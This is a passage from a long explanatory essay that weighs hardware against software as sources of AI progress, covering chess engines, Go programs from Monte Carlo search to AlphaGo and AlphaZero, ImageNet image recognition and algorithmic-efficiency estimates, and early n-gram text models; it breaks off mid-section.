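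The two figures are almost the same for Stockfish. Version 3 needs 32 times the compute to match version 13, and version 13 can match version 3 with about a thirtieth of the compute. The second figure comes from only ten games, but it suggests that little of the progress between 2013 and 2021 was adaptation to faster hardware. Programs had little to adapt to because the speed of affordable processors had increased only eightfold.

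With Stockfish 8, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship on about a fiftieth of the compute that the winner, Fritz, used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of that victory by a factor of well over a thousand, so hardware contributed far more than better programs at the 1995 level of play. Better programs contributed more at the 2015 level, because almost no amount of extra compute would have made Fritz play that well.

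In Hippke's first experiment, Stockfish 8's lead over the engines of the day similarly narrowed on machines as slow as a 386, a late-1980s processor on which no program can search far enough to play well. We would expect this from pruning, since a smaller b helps only when there are many plies to search.

In another forum thread, *Hardware vs Software*, Hyatt separated pure hardware and pure software gains from hybrid ones, in which faster machines let programmers do things that had been too slow before. He had seen hybrid gains in his own work. His earlier program Cray Blitz had features that relied on a supercomputer's ability to process whole lists of numbers at once and would have been too slow on an ordinary processor.

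Faster machines also helped programmers find improvements that work at any speed. A participant in *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?* pointed out that faster machines had made it possible to tune engines in extremely short games. Hippke explains that Stockfish's developers test most changes in games of about 30 seconds because they need thousands of games to tell whether a change helps. By his measurements, a good desktop from 2021 searches about 560 times as many positions per second as one from 1999, so the older machine would have needed more than four and a half hours to do the searching that the newer one does in 30 seconds. A 1990s desktop could have run Stockfish 8, but a programmer with only such desktops would have had great difficulty developing it.

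## Neural networks in chess and Go

Classical chess engines do almost all their computing during the game, while programs built on neural networks do much of theirs beforehand, in training. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which training sets using many examples. Anyone can then copy the finished network onto a machine far too weak to have trained it. If researchers swap programs between old and new computers, the network is copied along with the program and counts as software, even when most of its strength came from training on a large computer.

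### Why Go resisted faster machines

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points and try to surround more territory than the opponent. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*). Without pruning, a program that runs a thousand times faster can therefore look almost two plies further ahead in chess, but only one and a quarter in Go.

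Evaluating positions was a worse problem. Counting pieces works well in chess, but according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a Go player with less territory often has the better strategic position, and a stone can decide the game hundreds of moves later. The best formulas evaluated positions only as well as a beginner. Deeper search could not make up for this as it does in chess, because the consequences of a move lay further ahead than any computer could search.

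Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, did without such a formula. It estimates the value of a position by finishing the game many times with partly random moves and averaging the results. The program keeps a tree of positions and repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. Follow the most promising moves from the current position to the edge of the tree.
2. Play the rest of the game with quick, partly random moves (a roll-out).
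3. Update the number of visits and wins for every move along the path.
4. Add the first new position to the tree.

To find the most promising move in step 1, a common version of the method gives each move the score

W/N + C·√(log T / N),

where N is the number of simulated games that tried the move, W the number of those games won, T the number that passed through the position and C a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has hardly tried.

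Go programs rose from weak beginner grades to strong amateur level within a few years. The new method behind this rise, Monte Carlo tree search, needed fast computers. Pachi, a leading open-source program, simulated 100,000 games before each move, or millions of random moves for every real one. Then progress slowed. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) still rated programs far below the best human players, and *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes their level as stagnant for years before 2016.

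### What AlphaGo added

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and changed how the search chose and judged moves. Its policy network, trained on 30 million positions from human games, gives every legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few plausible ones. Its value network predicts the winner from the position alone. To train the value network, DeepMind had a stronger version of the policy network play against itself and took one position from each of 30 million games.

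More speed would have let the older programs run more roll-outs, making the average more precise, but it would still have been an average over games between weak players. The growing tree eventually corrects the errors from weak play, and with unlimited time the search finds the best move, but that can take extremely long. Simulating stronger players was impractical because the policy network needed 3 milliseconds to choose a move, compared with 2 microseconds for the crude rule used in roll-outs. A single run of the value network came close to the accuracy of roll-outs by the strong policy network, with 15,000 times less computation. In effect, DeepMind had simulated the slow games in advance and stored the lessons from them in the value network.

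Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo's parts separately. The stronger policy network, with no search at all, won 85% of its games against Pachi. In a tournament at five seconds a move, AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs. This corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 Elo, though one loss is too few to estimate the lead precisely. AlphaGo also ran on eight graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many simple operations at once. A version spread over many machines used more than twenty times the hardware, with 176 GPUs and 1,202 ordinary processors instead of 8 and 48. It won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, a lead of only 210 Elo.

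Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power when it beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. They multiply a hundredfold improvement in chips by a 75-fold increase in the number of processors, so on a logarithmic scale a little under half of the growth came from using more chips. The 75-fold figure is a guess, because they count 16 processors for each of AlphaGo's 2,248 chips, while just one of its specialised chips contained some 65,000 multiplying units. Their estimate also leaves out training. In an earlier match, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov, so it must have spent millions of times more computation on each one.

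Thompson and colleagues find that Go programs since 1990 gained 246 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, almost the same as the 242 they find for chess. But compute explains only 49% of the variation in strength in Go, compared with 88% in chess. One likely reason is that Go software improved in jumps, which scatter the programs around the fitted line, whereas steady improvement would have made the line steeper.

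The figure of 246, like the one for chess, probably overstates the effect of hardware. Even at that rate, the older programs would have needed over 20,000 times their compute to make up 1,080 points. The compute behind Go programs had been doubling about once a year, so this would have taken about fourteen years. Before AlphaGo, experts had expected a program that could beat a professional to be at least a decade away.

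But AlphaGo's method was partly a product of better hardware. Plaat recalls that games researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful, and that many students' theses had confirmed this. Opinion changed after 2013, when GPUs made it practical to train a network to play Atari video games from screen pixels.

### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games. It starts with random network weights and plays against itself, choosing moves with a tree search guided by the network. If the network initially rates a move that wins a pawn highest, the search may find a dangerous reply and spend more of its visits on a safer move. Training then adjusts the network so that its initial move probabilities are closer to the share of visits each move received, and its prediction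 of the winner is closer to the actual result. The next search starts from better estimates and can find improvements that the previous one missed.

Once trained, AlphaZero needs far less search than a classical engine. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it beat Stockfish at chess while searching 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Most of the computation went into training, which *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports took thousands of Google's specialised chips several days.

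Wu's own Go program, KataGo, cut the computation needed for this kind of training about 50-fold through better training methods and a better network design. After 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, it became stronger than the final version of ELF OpenGo, a copy of AlphaZero that had trained on thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Much of the reduction came from changes that are not specific to Go.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, shows how cheap the approach has become. A network with 6.3 million parameters learned chess from nothing in two and a half days on eight consumer GPUs, at a rental cost of $43.20. Braun then measured its strength against Stockfish 13 with a fixed number of positions per move:

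| Searches per move | Elo | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The diminishing returns resemble those of classical engines. Some of the decline at the bottom of the table comes from running several searches in parallel, which saves time but means each search has slightly less information to work from.

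Braun's training run contained about 100 billion searches, as many as the program would use for a million moves at its highest setting, or roughly 20,000 games. Playing more games than that uses more computation than the training did. The $43.20 also excludes the experiments that produced the recipe, many of which failed. For example, one scheme learned to give difficult positions more search. It matched the choices of a very deep search more closely, but networks trained with it were 60 to 100 points weaker.

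### The exchange rate between training and playing

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a board game in which two players place pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo, so a program with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two thirds of the games.

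Jones compares this to a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many numbers wins two thirds of the time, and a tenfold advantage is worth exactly 400 Elo. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found the same kind of relation in Connect Four and Pentago. The 500 points can't be compared with the 246 for Go, because Jones varied training compute within one method, while Thompson and colleagues compared many programs by the computing power each used.

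On the 9×9 board, Jones found that using ten times as much compute for training allowed compute during play to be cut by a factor of about fifteen with no loss of strength, until the search covered only a single position. Jones had expected improving play to take much less compute during play than during training. Jones's explanation for why it did not is that a search during play only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network for every position that might arise.

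This rate implies how to divide compute between training and play. Let T be the training compute, P the compute per move and n the number of moves the program will ever play. For a fixed playing strength, P is proportional to T^(−1.18). Total compute, T + nP, is smallest when T = 1.18·nP, so training should take about 54% of it. A program that will play a hundred times as many moves should use about eight times the training compute, which reduces the compute needed per move to about a twelfth.

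A small network seems to limit the gains from extra search. Braun trained a network with about a thirteenth of the full network's parameters on positions from the main run. It needed 100,000 searches per move to reach 2,873 points, while the full network needed around 1,000.

### A network for ordinary processors

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method, normally runs on GPUs. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke found that Leela scales down to old processors less well than the classical engine Stockfish 8. Leela would play at about 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 reaches that level with half the compute. Some older machines might be unable to run a large network.

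A factor of two is small compared with the other differences in computer chess, and 3,000 Elo is above Kasparov's rating. A 1990s desktop could therefore have played at champion level with an already trained network, but Braun's training run would have taken it about thirty years, even at a hundred positions a second. This closely matches Moravec's 1998 description of factory machines that learn once and copy the result into every robot.

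In August 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* described how the engine combined its classical search with an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a design first used in shogi programs. Most of the board stays the same after a move, so the engine recalculates only the affected parts of the network. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor, and the rest of the engine searches as before. The first network learned from Stockfish's own evaluations of millions of positions and raised the engine's rating by about 93 points in a test of 60,000 games.

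Stockfish 12 followed in September. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put its total gain over version 11 at about 130 Elo points, and a test of 49,862 games quoted in the forum thread *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?* found a gain within two points of that. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, call this the engine's largest gain between versions from 2015 to 2023.

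The jump looks less dramatic when measured in compute. In the thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020), Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival engine Komodo, guessed that Stockfish 11 would need three to four times the speed to match Stockfish 12. At the rate affordable processors improved between 2013 and 2021, that speedup would take four or five years.

Stockfish's developers removed the handwritten evaluation from the code in August 2023, by which time it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version to rely on networks alone.

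Later that year, the Stockfish team said that version 17 could match version 14's analysis at least six times faster. Version 14 had come out in 2021, so the software's speed had doubled about every fifteen months. Hardware speed at a constant price had doubled about every thirty-two months in the period that Hippke measured. The comparison is rough because the sixfold figure comes from the team itself and describes practical use. The two 2026 releases kept a similar pace, with Stockfish 18 gaining up to 46 points and Stockfish 19 up to 44.

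Elo gains now understate the improvement because the best engines draw most of their games against each other. Version 19 won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost against version 18.

### Software, data or past compute

The training data for Stockfish's networks has grown much faster than the engine's rating. Stockfish 12 was trained on millions of positions and Stockfish 13 on billions. For Stockfish 14, the Leela team supplied billions of positions evaluated by its own, larger network. Stockfish 18 used over 100 billion positions of Leela data, and Stockfish 19 used hundreds of billions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish thus uses a network that approximates the evaluations of a larger one with less computation, and combines it with a much faster search than Leela's.

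For someone who installs the new version on an old laptop, all of this is software progress, since the same machine plays better. The answer changes if compute includes the operations used to make the program. The Stockfish team can train a good network in a couple of hours, but most of the computation goes into producing the evaluations it learns from. If Leela examined 500 positions to evaluate each position in version 18's data, the average that Braun assumes for self-play, producing the data would have required 50 trillion runs of a network, which would have taken AlphaZero's match machine twenty years. The Leela project published its data freely, so the Stockfish team did not have to do this computation itself.

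The ChessDB database is a purer case of stored compute. Hundreds of processor cores ran Stockfish continuously for a year and a half to extend it, and it now holds more than 45 billion analysed positions. A chess program that looks up a move there benefits from a long search without performing one, and with no improvement to its algorithm.

Ordinary programming also depends on compute. Volunteers lend their machines to test proposed changes to Stockfish, and by 2023 the testing system could use tens of thousands of cores, according to Neowin's *Stockfish 16 gets an even higher Elo rating*. A swap test attributes every improvement found this way to software.

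The gain from version 12 probably came more from the idea than from the computing used to carry it out. If Stockfish had spent a second on each of three million positions, a single processor core would have finished in five weeks, so programmers would have had enough computing power to build a similar network years earlier. Later versions rely far more on stored compute, but they also have new network designs and better search, and the team reports only the combined gain in its release notes. To separate the causes, someone would have to train the network designs of versions 12 and 19 on each other's data.

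## Image recognition

Image recognition allows a cleaner comparison than chess because, from 2010, many groups trained their programs on the same data. The data came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that crowdsourced workers had sorted into over 20,000 categories. An annual competition gave every entrant about 1.2 million of these photographs, in 1,000 categories, and tested the programs on photographs not used in training. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, puts the top-5 error of a trained person at about 5%.

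### Features designed by hand

Before 2012, the leading programs recognised objects in two stages. First, a hand-designed procedure turned the image into a list of numbers, called features. Then a fairly simple learning method worked out which features went with which category. The two most popular kinds of feature, SIFT and HOG, count the edges in each block of an image by their direction, so a bicycle wheel gives much the same counts whatever colour the bicycle is.

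Programs of this kind won the ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Progress was also slow in object detection, the task of finding and labelling each object in a picture. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues wrote in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) that researchers made small gains between 2010 and 2012 by combining several systems or slightly varying successful ones. Computers kept getting faster in those years, so progress in vision fitted the claim that Shulman and Sandberg made in October 2010.

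*Do We Need More Training Data?* (Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues, 2015) tested whether these methods were simply short of data, using a new collection of about 50,000 photographs of 11 kinds of object, roughly ten times the standard training set. The detectors stored several templates for each object, such as a bus from the front and a bus from the side. Performance levelled off at around ten templates with a hundred examples each. Some off-the-shelf programs got worse with more data, and the researchers had to readjust how closely the programs fitted their examples. Detectors that built templates out of shared parts also levelled off, but they did much better with the same features, so the learning method was a large part of the problem.

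One older method kept improving with more data. *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015) reports that the share of objects found by a detector with a separate template for every training example rose by over 20 percentage points when it had the full training set. It still performed worse overall than the standard part-based detector, which improved only modestly with the extra data.

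### The jump in 2012

In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, cut the winning error to 16.4%. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The runner-up used hand-designed features and had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Within a year, most entrants had switched to neural networks.

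| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Cut since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | hand-designed features | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | hand-designed features | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 37% |

The error rate fell by the most percentage points in 2012, but by a larger proportion in 2014 and 2015. In proportional terms, AlexNet looks more like the start of a faster trend than a single leap. The blogger srconstantin first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing, then withdrew the claim after looking at the logarithm of the error, which had improved at a roughly steady rate from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012.

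### Network, images and graphics processors

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of adjustable numbers, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Later layers do the same with the output of earlier ones. Training sets the filters from labelled examples, so nobody has to design the features. Girshick and colleagues found that the first layer of such a network detects edges and colours, while some units in later layers respond to people or text.

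Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old when AlexNet appeared. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989, and such networks were popular in the 1990s until support vector machines, a rival learning method, displaced them. AlexNet was much larger, with 60 million parameters, and added a few techniques. These included a new one called dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it relies less on memorised details.

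AlexNet also needed ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs and the speed of graphics processors (GPUs). *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports that GPUs train large networks more than 50 times faster than ordinary processors. At that ratio, a week of training on GPUs would have taken about a year without them.

Other groups had already combined two of the three ingredients. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) used GPUs to train convolutional networks in days instead of months, but on small collections of images. The networks achieved the best published results on three benchmarks, including an error rate of 0.35% on handwritten digits. On small colour photographs, with 5,000 training examples for each of ten categories, their error rate was still 19.5%.

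A team from the University of Amsterdam had ImageNet and a GPU but used hand-designed features. It won the 2011 object localization contest with an error rate of 42.5%, and AlexNet achieved 34.2% a year later.

The remaining combination, training a large convolutional network on a million images without a GPU, would have been possible but very slow in 2012 and infeasible in 1989. LeCun's workstation took three days to train the digit reader. AlexNet's training took about seven million times as many operations, so the same workstation would have needed some 60,000 years.

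It therefore makes little sense to credit the jump to hardware or software alone. If nearly all of a gain appears only when three things are present together, Shapley attribution gives each of them a third, whatever they are. The order in which they became available is more informative. The type of network existed two decades before there was enough computing power and enough images for it. Once GPUs and ImageNet were both available, researchers took only about three years to combine them with the right network. Hardware overhang was therefore brief here compared with the decade or so that Hippke estimated for chess.

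A trained network needed much less computing power to run. Girshick and colleagues applied AlexNet's design to object detection. The detection training sets were too small for such a large network, so they trained it on ImageNet first and then adjusted it with the detection data. On a standard benchmark, it scored 53.7 out of 100 for finding objects without false alarms, compared with 35.1 for an older system that examined the same regions of each image. The new program was also much faster than the older one. It took 13 seconds per image on a GPU and 53 seconds on an ordinary processor, only about four times as long.

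### A 1989 network with the methods of 2022

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt LeCun's digit reader in 2022 to see how much modern methods could improve it. The original data had disappeared, so he reconstructed a similar set from a later collection of digits. The rebuilt program misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, or 4.1%, compared with the 5.0% LeCun's team reported. It trained in 90 seconds on a laptop, about 3,000 times as fast as on the 1989 workstation.

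This speed alone would not have made the program much more accurate, since running the original training for longer gave no substantial improvement. Changing how the program measured and corrected its errors reduced the mistakes from 82 to 72 with no extra training. Karpathy then shifted the training images by a pixel at random to add variety, and introduced dropout and a simpler formula for the network's units. These changes reduced the mistakes to 32.

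Erdil and Besiroglu cite this as a gain that needed no additional compute or data. It needed no more data, and the finished program took no more compute to run, but the final version trained for 80 passes through the images instead of 23. Better methods made the extra passes useful, but they would have extended training on the 1989 workstation from three days to almost 12.

Karpathy also tried a training set about seven times as large. The results form a small swap test, with data in place of machines:

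| Mistakes in 2,007 digits | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| **1989 methods** | 82 | 54 |
| **2022 methods** | 32 | 24 |

Better methods alone removed 50 mistakes and more data alone removed 28, but together they removed only 58. Their effects overlap because both stop the network from memorising its training images. The larger training set also needed more compute. With the old methods, the network processed about 30 times as many images as in the original run.

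Some modern methods did not help at this size. Karpathy built a tiny vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. With about as many parameters and operations as the 1989 network, it performed worse. Several other inventions of the past three decades mainly help stabilise the training of much larger networks. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that some of the apparent progress in vision may be adaptation to bigger computers, a possibility Christiano also raised for chess. Karpathy judged that someone taken back to 1989 with today's knowledge would soon have needed a bigger computer to improve the program further.

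### The falling cost of matching AlexNet

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* tracks software progress after 2012. Hernandez and Brown trained public versions of well-known designs on ImageNet until each matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, then counted the operations used. A better design may reduce this count by needing fewer passes through the images or fewer operations in each pass.

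| Network | Saving in passes | Saving in operations per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet, for example, used more operations per pass than AlexNet but needed only one eleventh as many passes. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute required fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have cut the cost of computing 11-fold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, software contributed about three fifths of the combined fall in cost.

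The 44-fold figure depends on several details. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62. If training had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Reducing the size of the network's adjustments more smoothly during training often changed a new design's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Other details make the figure too low. Nobody had tuned the newer networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly, and the tested version of AlexNet probably started from better initial settings than the original.

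Part of EfficientNet's advantage also comes from earlier computing. Its creators used an automatic search through designs, but the 44-fold figure includes only the final training run. Past compute therefore appears as better software, as with the positions that Leela evaluated for Stockfish. The effect on the total is limited, since EfficientNet improved on ShuffleNet by a factor of 1.8.

A much larger omission is the 2012 jump in accuracy itself. The measurement begins with AlexNet, so it excludes progress from the methods that made AlexNet's accuracy possible. Hernandez and Brown suggest that the 44-fold figure may greatly understate progress for this reason. Including the jump would require estimating how much compute the hand-designed programs would have needed to reach an error of 16.4%. If those programs levelled off as the detectors in Zhu and colleagues' experiments did, the amount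 could be enormous, or no amount might have been enough.

Moore's law describes how much compute a fixed budget buys, but the leading laboratories' budgets were growing. The compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiply this by the 25-fold software gain up to 2018 to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about a fifth of that rise. If chips improved eightfold in those six years, as Moore's law implies, they account for about an eighth, and the remaining two thirds came from spending more and running more chips in parallel.

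The cost of training a network can fall faster than the number of operations required. In DawnBench, a contest for cheap and fast training, the cost of matching the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard 2015 network, fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Hernandez and Brown measured only a tenfold reduction in operations for the same accuracy over four years. They attribute the difference partly to cheaper cloud computing and to programs that use more of a GPU's capacity, a form of software progress that counting operations does not capture.

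### An estimate from published models

Erdil and Besiroglu worked from published results instead of retraining networks. They extended an existing collection of 124 models tested on ImageNet, taking no more than three from any paper. They left out re-implementations and designs that came from automatic search. Their measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the program's first guess is right, and their formula is

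accuracy = σ(C) · σ(D),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C represents effective compute and D effective data, both in logarithms. With the fitted values, they are

C = 0.889 + 0.159 · (year − 2012) + 0.154 · ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 · (year − 2012) + 0.063 · ln(images),

with compute and images as multiples of AlexNet's.

For AlexNet, both logarithms are zero, so the formula gives σ(0.889) · σ(1.783), or 0.71 × 0.86, which is an accuracy of 61%. AlexNet's actual accuracy was about 63%. Ten times the compute would raise the prediction to 66%. Because the two terms multiply, the predicted accuracy of a 2012 method with AlexNet's number of images cannot exceed 86% even with unlimited compute, though more data would raise that limit.

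Each year of better methods adds 0.159 to C, as much as multiplying compute by 2.8. That implies effective compute doubles about every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on random resamples of their data, the average doubling time was nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. The interval is wide because the dataset is small and several different sets of values fit it almost equally well. The formula also assumes a constant rate of progress, so it cannot show whether software improved faster in some years than in others. The effect of better use of data was too small to distinguish from zero.

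To divide the improvement between any two models, the paper uses Shapley attribution:

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

More data explains none of the gains of ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 over AlexNet, because all three trained on the same number of images. The last three models, BiT-L and the vision transformers ViT-H/14 and ViT-e, trained on far more. Better algorithms account for most of the early progress but less than a third of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e. These shares change little if the calculation uses the log odds of a correct answer instead of accuracy. Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of the progress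 over the whole period to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data.

If better chips supplied about 30% of the growth in compute, as they have in recent AI, they would account for only about 13% of the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-e. This estimate is rough because the formula is not linear and the split between chips and spending may have been different for vision.

### Nine months or sixteen

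Erdil and Besiroglu object that the result of retraining can change about tenfold with the choice of target. They base this objection on their own formula, by which the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60%, every 6.7 months for 80%, every 5.4 months for 84% and every 0.67 months for 88%.

Nearly all of this tenfold range comes from the hardest target. An accuracy of 88% is above the formula's maximum for a 2012 method with a million images. Near that maximum, a slight improvement in methods enormously reduces the compute needed. The choice matters much less for targets well below it. Hernandez and Brown made a similar check by retraining to the accuracy of ResNet-50 and found a halving time of 17 months, close to their 16 months for AlexNet.

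Erdil and Besiroglu's own calculation gives less than eight months at roughly AlexNet's accuracy, so the choice of target does little to explain why one paper finds nine months and the other sixteen. Faster software libraries would not explain the gap either, although Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that they help retrained old networks and so hide some progress. Both papers estimate compute by counting operations, and a faster library changes only how quickly a chip performs them. The disagreement may be mostly noise, since the interval of 4 to 25 months around the nine-month estimate includes 16.

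### What more images bought

For five years after AlexNet, networks and GPUs improved while the standard training set stayed at about a million images. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of a much larger set, JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images. An algorithm had labelled the images using web text, links and user feedback, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

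Researchers trained a 101-layer network on JFT-300M, which has roughly 250 times as many images as ImageNet, and then adjusted it for various tasks. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, a small gain for that much more data. In object detection, the score rose from 34.3 to 37.4 when training used ImageNet first and then JFT-300M. About 11% of ImageNet's test images had near-duplicates in JFT-300M, but removing them made no significant difference.

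Sun and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. The survey *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that a second group found the same pattern with images from Instagram. In both cases, the size of the network limited the benefit. Sun and colleagues' 152-layer network gained 3 points in object detection from the larger collection, and their 50-layer network gained 1.9. An earlier experiment with 100 million images from Flickr had found no further gain in detection. Sun and colleagues suspected that its networks were too small.

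Part of this logarithmic gain comes from compute. The network made four passes over every subset, so training on 300 million images took 30 times as many steps as training on 10 million. Within the largest run, longer training raised the detection score from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.8 after four. Training on ImageNet alone had given 34.5 after 150 passes, by which time the network had mostly stopped improving. The larger collection may have helped mainly by letting the network learn more from additional compute. The researchers had planned about ten passes, but even four took two months on 50 GPUs.

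The number of images is also a poor measure of their value. A network trained on 30 million images from JFT-300M had a detection score of 31.9, below the 34.5 of a network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs, although both had trained for a broadly similar number of steps. Networks trained on 30 million images did almost equally well whether the labels covered about 1,000 categories or 18,000.

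*Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) describes another tenfold increase in dataset size, from 300 million images to nearly 3 billion. The model trained on the larger dataset was better even before the two models had each seen 300 million images. At that point, neither model had seen any image twice, so both had learned from the same number of different images. The advantage must have come from which images the larger dataset contained or how Google had labelled them. This part of the gain needed no extra compute, so it counts as software progress, even though it came from a bigger dataset.

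## Text processing before neural networks

In image recognition, a larger collection of photographs helped most when the network and its training run grew too. The text programs of the 2000s were much simpler, and many kept improving as long as researchers gave them more text. Cheap storage and processing helped these programs mainly by letting them learn from more words. *Why early singularities are softer* lists text processing and larger datasets separately among the things faster hardware had helped, but the two were closely connected.

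### Predicting words by counting

Speech recognisers and translation programs often have to pick the most likely of several candidate sentences. For decades, most of them used an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. The model estimates the chance that "door" follows "close the" by dividing the number of times "close the door" occurs in its training text by the number of times "close the" occurs.

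Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2013) give real counts from a huge collection of text:

| Preceding words | Occurrences | Followed by "door" | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 23,135,851,162 | 14,112,454 | 0.06% |
| close the | 3,785,230 | 191,125 | 5.0% |
| please close the | 13,951 | 3,380 | 24% |

Longer sequences give more precise predictions, but they are rarer. In the same counts, "first" follows "the" 198 million times but never follows "please close the". A model based only on four-word sequences would therefore assign "Please close the first window on the left" a probability of zero.

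More text can never fill all these gaps. English has roughly 100,000 words, which allow about 10 billion pairs and 10^15 triples, according to the blog post *using google as language model* (2006). A trillion words of text can contain at most a thousandth of those triples. Most of the others are nonsense, but some are ordinary phrases that nobody happened to write. Researchers therefore use smoothing, which Chen and Goodman (1999) describe as raising low and zero probabilities and lowering high ones.

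Training an n-gram model takes only about one pass through the text, so training compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. A curve of performance against data therefore also roughly shows performance against compute.

Storage also affects performance. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) measures this effect using perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. A model that stored 15 million sequences of up to three words had a perplexity of 190, and one that stored 7.7 billion had a perplexity of 132. Allowing sequences of up to five words reduced perplexity to 108, using a table less than twice as large as the second model's.

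### From a million words to a billion

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, measured how much additional training text helped programs with a narrow task. A program is given a sentence with one word hidden and must choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so training examples are free. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times as much as anyone had used for this task, and tested the programs on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*.

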